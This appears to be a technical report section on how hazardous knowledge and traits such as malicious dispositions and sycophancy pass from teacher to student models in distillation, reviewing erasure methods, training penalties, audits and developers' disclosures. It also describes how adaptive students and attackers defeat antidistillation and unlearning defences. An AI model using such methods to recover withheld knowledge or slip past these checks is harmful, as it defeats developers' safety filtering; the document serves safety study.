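In hidden-state distillation, a developer can try to remove a concept from the teacher's activations before the student matches them. The simplest method starts with two sets of text, one that involves the concept and one that doesn't. If $\bar h$ is the average hidden state and $u$ is a direction of length 1 that points from one set's average to the other's, the edited hidden state is

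$$h'=h-u\,\big(u\cdot(h-\bar h)\big)$$

This gives both sets the same average, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart by their averages. The LEACE method generalises this to hidden states with correlated components. It makes the smallest average change that prevents every linear probe from doing better than a constant guess.

A student could still learn the concept in other ways. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 0 for ordinary dyes, and +1 or −1 equally often for dyes made with quenite. Its average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE would have nothing to erase. A student network could tell the two kinds of dye apart by squaring the number.

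Blank and colleagues found that removing one direction from a teacher's hidden states almost eliminated the transfer of a preference for cats to the student. That is encouraging for single dispositions, but hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts. Erasing just the first digit of the Orrin House code can take up to nine directions, because the digit has ten possible values. Erasing thousands of facts could use up a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and leave little for the student to learn.

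Erasing the broader concept of dyeing would take fewer directions, but it would also remove harmless information. It might not remove the connection between "Orvane" and "quenite", since a model could represent that separately. The developer would have to edit every layer the student matches, because a concept erased from one layer could still be present in another.

### Restraining the student

Two papers from September 2026 describe methods that leave the teacher's text unchanged and limit how the student changes. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues propose liminal training in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). The student trains on the teacher's text with an added penalty for moving away from the student's original probabilities. The penalty stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then gradually falls to zero.

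The tests covered five models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. When students trained on mathematics solutions written by teachers that favoured particular animals, ordinary training raised the average probability of the favoured animal by 3.32 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. The students' mathematics scores rose by 23.0 points under ordinary training and 22.2 under liminal training.

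In another experiment, the teacher solved mathematics problems in French. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was tested in English.

| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The penalty worked best early in training. The student could still learn mathematics from French text without adopting French as its usual language.

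It would do less against an unfamiliar fact. Suppose the student minimises the forward KL divergence from the teacher, plus $\lambda$ times the divergence from its own original probabilities $p_0$. Ignoring the higher temperature that Yanagisawa and colleagues use for the penalty, the best the student can do is

$$p(v)=\frac{q(v)+\lambda\,p_0(v)}{1+\lambda}$$

At full strength ($\lambda=1$), this is the average of the two distributions. The student's target for "quenite" would be 0.1 instead of 0.2, and would return to 0.2 as the penalty disappeared.

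Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, use a more targeted penalty. They compare the probabilities a model gives to the teacher's answers when told to have the unwanted trait and when given neutral instructions. The difference gives a direction to monitor during training, and the student is penalized only if it moves too far along that direction. For students trained on number sequences from a malicious teacher, the penalty reduced the share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

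Their results also help explain why it is hard to stop this transfer by removing individual examples. An example's score barely predicted its immediate effect on the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. But when they sorted examples into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, many small effects accumulated, and the correlation between a group's average score and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85.

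This method also suits dispositions better than facts. A developer can instruct an ordinary model to act maliciously and measure the resulting direction, but can't instruct a filtered student to recall the Orrin House code without including the code in the instruction. Both papers tested students on sampled text, so neither shows how well its method would work with logits.

### Where audits can find a transferred trait

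Madl's June 2026 paper asks when a developer can detect unwanted transfer. Some of its experiments used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each student started from the same random weights as its teacher and trained only on extra outputs unrelated to digits. Before training, Madl calculated

$$\text{coverage}=\cos(d_0,\Delta_T)$$

where $d_0$ is the direction of the student's first weight update and $\Delta_T$ is the change in the teacher's weights when it learned the digits. Across 54 kinds of training input, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well the student later recognised digits.

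The test was unreliable in pretrained language models. In Qwen, it did no better than chance on preferences for masked words. The preference also passed to RedPajama-3B, which was pretrained separately, as readily as to a copy of the teacher's base model. The favoured word reached an average probability of 0.58 in RedPajama-3B and 0.53 in the copy. An auditor therefore can't assume that separate pretraining prevents this kind of transfer.

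Checking the finished student worked much better. Madl compared its word probabilities on neutral prompts with those of control students and looked for unusually large increases. This separated affected students from controls almost perfectly, and the favoured word was among the top five candidates for all 32 students in each of two model families. But a preference shows up on many prompts, while a leaked fact might make "quenite" more likely only in sentences about the Orvane process, so the developer would need test sentences on the withheld subject to find it this way.

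Sycophancy was harder to detect. Madl masked words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" during distillation, but in one Gemma model, students still acquired 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Masking similar words reduced this only to 59%. Four kinds of audit failed to detect the sycophancy reliably in two model families. It depended on how the model processed a claim, so auditors had no single word to look for. Skills may be hard to audit for the same reason, though Madl didn't test any.

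### Students that adapt to the defence

Most of these trials used a student that trained in a standard way on everything it received. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It studies providers who want to stop outsiders from copying a model's reasoning. Without requesting extra data, the paper's adaptive student estimates how much each reasoning trace would improve its performance on a separate set of problems, then gives the most useful traces more weight in training.

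They tested two defences. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher less likely to write text that would improve a student. Product of Experts mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a small stand-in for the student:

$$q_{\text{released}}(v)\propto q(v)^{1-\gamma}\,p(v)^{\gamma}$$

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate text |
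|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | About 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| Product of Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |

With antidistillation sampling, the student appeared to lose 23 percentage points, but an adaptive student lost only about five. The ranking of the two defences also reversed. Allouah and colleagues regard even these results as a lower bound on leakage, because a more capable attacker could also choose new prompts or rewrite the traces.

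Product of Experts could also help a developer who wants to withhold knowledge from its own student. If the filtered student were the second model, the mixture would suppress words to which the student assigns very low probability. With $\gamma=0.65$, the setting in the table, the probability of "quenite" would fall from 0.2 to about 0.0001. The mixture would protect the gate code much less. If the teacher gave the right digit 99.9% and the student gave each of the ten digits 10%, the mixture would still give the right digit about 73%. It would also suppress harmless new words. No published experiment appears to have tested this use.

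A developer distilling its own teacher may also select the most useful examples, which could undo a defence by accident. Anyone who later fine-tunes a released student can choose a method aimed at its particular defence. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a defence called RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's hidden states on unwanted text, resisted several relearning attacks. It was much weaker when the attacker slightly shrank and perturbed the model's weights before fine-tuning.

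## What developers disclose about their pipelines

How much hazardous knowledge a student could gain from its teacher depends on the form of distillation and on what the developer filtered out of the teacher's training data and outputs. Developers' technical reports usually describe the form of distillation but contain little about this filtering.

### Logits in pretraining

Google DeepMind has used distillation to pretrain open models. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training smaller models to match a large teacher's probabilities for each token, and notes that Google also used distillation for Gemini 1.5, one of its commercial models.

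According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), all the Gemma 3 models, which have 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, learned from a teacher's probabilities while pretraining on 2 trillion to 14 trillion tokens. At each position, Google sampled 256 tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000, favouring those the teacher gave higher probabilities. It set the target probability of every other token to zero and rescaled the sampled tokens' probabilities to add up to one.

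Random sampling sometimes includes unlikely tokens that top-k truncation would always drop. If the 256 draws were independent, they would almost certainly include "quenite", which has a probability of 0.2. They would include "tarrow", which has a probability of 0.0001, at about one position in 40, whereas keeping only the top 100 tokens would always exclude it.

Google does not name the teacher or describe its training data. In Google's tests, a smaller teacher produced a better student in short training runs, but a larger teacher did so in long ones. This gives a developer that trains on trillions of tokens a reason to use the largest teacher available, which will usually also contain more hazardous knowledge.

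Google also made compressed versions of Gemma 3, typically by training them for 5,000 steps on the probabilities of the uncompressed models. This is a form of distillation, but it normally adds no knowledge because the teacher is the uncompressed version of the same model. It could restore hazardous knowledge if a developer removed that knowledge from the main model and then used an older copy as the teacher.

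*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not mention distillation. It describes pretraining and post-training (the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant) as similar to Gemma 3's. Google may therefore have used distillation again, but the report does not give the number of logits per token or any information about a teacher.

### Text and grades in post-training

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes distilling six smaller models in two steps. These models first trained on text written by their teachers, with and without reasoning traces. They then wrote their own responses, and training moved their logits towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

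Alibaba's description of the second step mentions a KL divergence but not its direction. The direction made a large difference to how many new facts Tang and Yang's student models learned. Even if Alibaba used reverse KL, training on the teacher's text first could have undone some of its protection.

Qwen3's pretraining also included sampled-text distillation, with older Qwen2.5 models writing trillions of the tokens as textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. If 0.1% of a trillion such tokens were hazardous and a screen caught 98% of those, 20 million hazardous tokens would remain.

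In 2026, several developers used on-policy distillation to merge specialist models into one. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists this way, with a 250-billion-parameter model. As in *DeepSeek-V4*, the student receives the teacher's full probability distribution at every position. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists, each of which scores the student's text in its own subject. Motif's software can use full distributions, but its developers state that they didn't use them. The student received only the teacher's log-probability for each token the student had written, so a teacher could not directly reward a hazardous word that the student never wrote.

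Specialist teachers built from the student's own base model should also carry less risk than a separately trained teacher, because the base model already has all their pretraining knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes building a safety teacher this way. But later training could still give a specialist hazardous knowledge, for example about cyberattacks, and a shared base makes it easier for unwanted tendencies to pass to the student.

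Some developers deliberately include dangerous requests in their distillation data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting English and Korean prompts, some harmful, to teach a model to respond safely. A reasoning model receives each prompt with one of 50 safety specifications and writes an answer. The developers keep the original requests, responses and information about their sources, then validate and filter the converted examples. The specification should make hazardous answers rarer, but the filter would need to check the reasoning traces too.

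### Filtering the data, the teacher and its outputs

The table summarises what these reports disclose about training data and distillation. A developer may have taken a step that its report doesn't mention.

| Practice | Stated | Stated not to | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's probabilities | Gemma 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, Solar Open 2, Motif 3 (written token only) | Motif 3 (full distributions) | Gemma 4 |
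| General safety filtering of pretraining data | Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Beam | | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Pretraining filter for weapons knowledge | | | Gemma 3, Gemma 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, Beam (plans to detect individual harms later) |
| Safety filtering of model-written text in post-training | Gemma 3, Gemma 4 | | Qwen3 |
| Hazard filtering of the teacher's probabilities | | | Gemma 3, Qwen3 |
| Source of the teacher's pretraining data | Qwen3 and Beam's safety teacher (same as the student's) | | Gemma 3 |

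Qwen3's teachers and students used the same pretraining collection, so any filter on that collection covered both. A larger teacher could still learn more than a smaller student from hazardous documents the filter missed, and pass that knowledge on to the student. Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for subject, educational value and safety. These labels could support a hazard filter, but Alibaba doesn't describe removing any subject in its account of the data.

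DeepSeek removed automatically generated and templated web pages to protect the model's quality. It also prioritized scientific papers and technical reports, which a weapons filter would particularly need to check.

Gemma 3 is the closest of these models to a filtered student with an unfiltered teacher. Google reports considerable safety filtering of the student's pretraining text, but doesn't disclose whether it applied the same filter to the teacher's data. Google also removed examples with unsafe or toxic model outputs from the post-training data. Neither filter would have changed the teacher's probabilities on the text that remained.

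Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks with multiple-choice questions, tested chemical hazards separately, and concluded that the models knew little about these areas. But it published no scores and no comparison with an unfiltered model, so the result doesn't show whether filtering was the reason. The models may have known too little science in general. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 42.4% on the GPQA science questions, where guessing would score 25%.

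Gemma 4's largest model scored 84.3% on the same test, and its smallest scored 43.4%. Part of the increase probably comes from reasoning before answering, which Gemma 3 did not do. Even so, the finding of little weapons knowledge in Gemma 3 is weak evidence about Gemma 4, and the Gemma 4 report includes no comparable test.

Vague descriptions of filtering make pipelines hard to compare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that model cards, the short documents published with models, often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computation this took. The filter settings that O'Brien and colleagues used removed between 2% and 9% of documents in the final stage of pretraining, and a developer could describe any of these settings as safety filtering.

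### Who can use each form

Outside users of a closed model usually receive only its text and perhaps a few token probabilities. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) used an OpenAI service that returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each step, which usually added up to nearly 1. Training on these probabilities helped in some settings on one dataset but did not help on another dataset.

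Even five tokens would include "quenite" after "The Orvane process uses". To see it, an outsider would first have to get the service to continue that text, which a service that returned only chat responses might not allow.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on any text and record its logits and hidden states. The original developer's hazard classifiers don't apply to this use. Mansurov and colleagues, who work at universities, used Qwen3 and Gemma models as teachers for logit distillation.

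Filtering a model before releasing its weights can't prevent hazardous knowledge from leaking into it later. Another developer could download the filtered model and distil an unfiltered open-weight teacher into it, perhaps only to improve its mathematics. That developer might not know what the original filter removed.

### What each form costs

Storage is the most obvious drawback of using a teacher's probabilities. The table shows storage estimates for 14 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the largest Gemma 3 model. The estimates use 4 bytes for each token's identity, 2 bytes for each other number, and a hidden state of 7,168 numbers, the width of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

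| What the developer stores | Bytes per position | Total for 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token | 4 | 56 terabytes |
| 256 logits and their tokens | 1,536 | 22 petabytes |
| The last hidden state | 14,336 | 201 petabytes |
| All 262,144 logits | 524,288 | 7.3 exabytes |

The last option would take too much storage for most developers. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes keeping only the top $k$ logits to save storage. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) considers values of $k$ as low as 15, for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It also cites earlier experiments in which severe truncation made students worse, which gives developers a reason to keep more than the minimum number of logits.

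A developer that stores the teacher's outputs doesn't have to run the teacher during training and can check the stored probabilities for flagged tokens in advance. That check would have the same weaknesses as masking.

On-policy distillation doesn't allow this, because the student keeps writing new text that the teacher must grade. With a dozen large teachers, even loading the right one becomes difficult. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes full-vocabulary grading by several teachers as "trivial to write down and expensive to serve". Using a single log-probability per token reduces the data to transfer, but also gives the student less information.

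Logit distillation is simplest when the two models share a vocabulary, but even models from one family can differ slightly. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) describes distilling Gemma 3 4B, which has 262,208 output positions, into Gemma 3 1B, which has 262,144. The extra positions were one image marker and 63 with no assigned token, so the experimenters dropped them and rescaled the teacher's probabilities. Models from different families often split words differently, and matching their vocabularies can discard many tokens.

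Outsiders can still use logit distillation despite these requirements. The Gemma experiment ran on a processor with 32 gigabytes of memory, so the method doesn't require a data centre for models of this size. Students trained only on text needed even less memory because the teacher didn't have to be loaded alongside them.

### Recording where the teacher came from

A model's provenance is the record of what it was made from. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes provenance and security as "paramount" for open models used by businesses, but does not name a teacher model.

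An auditor judging the risk of leakage would need to know which version of the teacher the developer used and how that teacher's pretraining data was filtered. They would also need to know the form of distillation, the number of logits kept and the temperature. Checking the training text can't replace this information, because Mansurov and colleagues found that a hidden refusal rule passed to students through logits but hardly at all through text.

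The record may have to cover several generations of models. Qwen3-0.6B learned from a larger Qwen3 model, and both had trained on text written by Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen2.5 had hazardous knowledge, some of it could have reached Qwen3-0.6B through the smaller model's own pretraining or through its teacher. An auditor who looked only at the last distillation step would miss the pretraining route.

Even an accurate record doesn't guarantee that the developer used the intended model. In an early run for *Inherited or Learned?*, the software did not recognise the names of a saved teacher's weights and replaced the language weights with random numbers without warning. The experimenters discarded the run and restarted with new students, this time checking that each teacher still showed the behaviour they were studying. A developer with a cleaned teacher could test the loaded copy on the withheld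 subject just before distillation, in case the software had loaded an older, unfiltered version.
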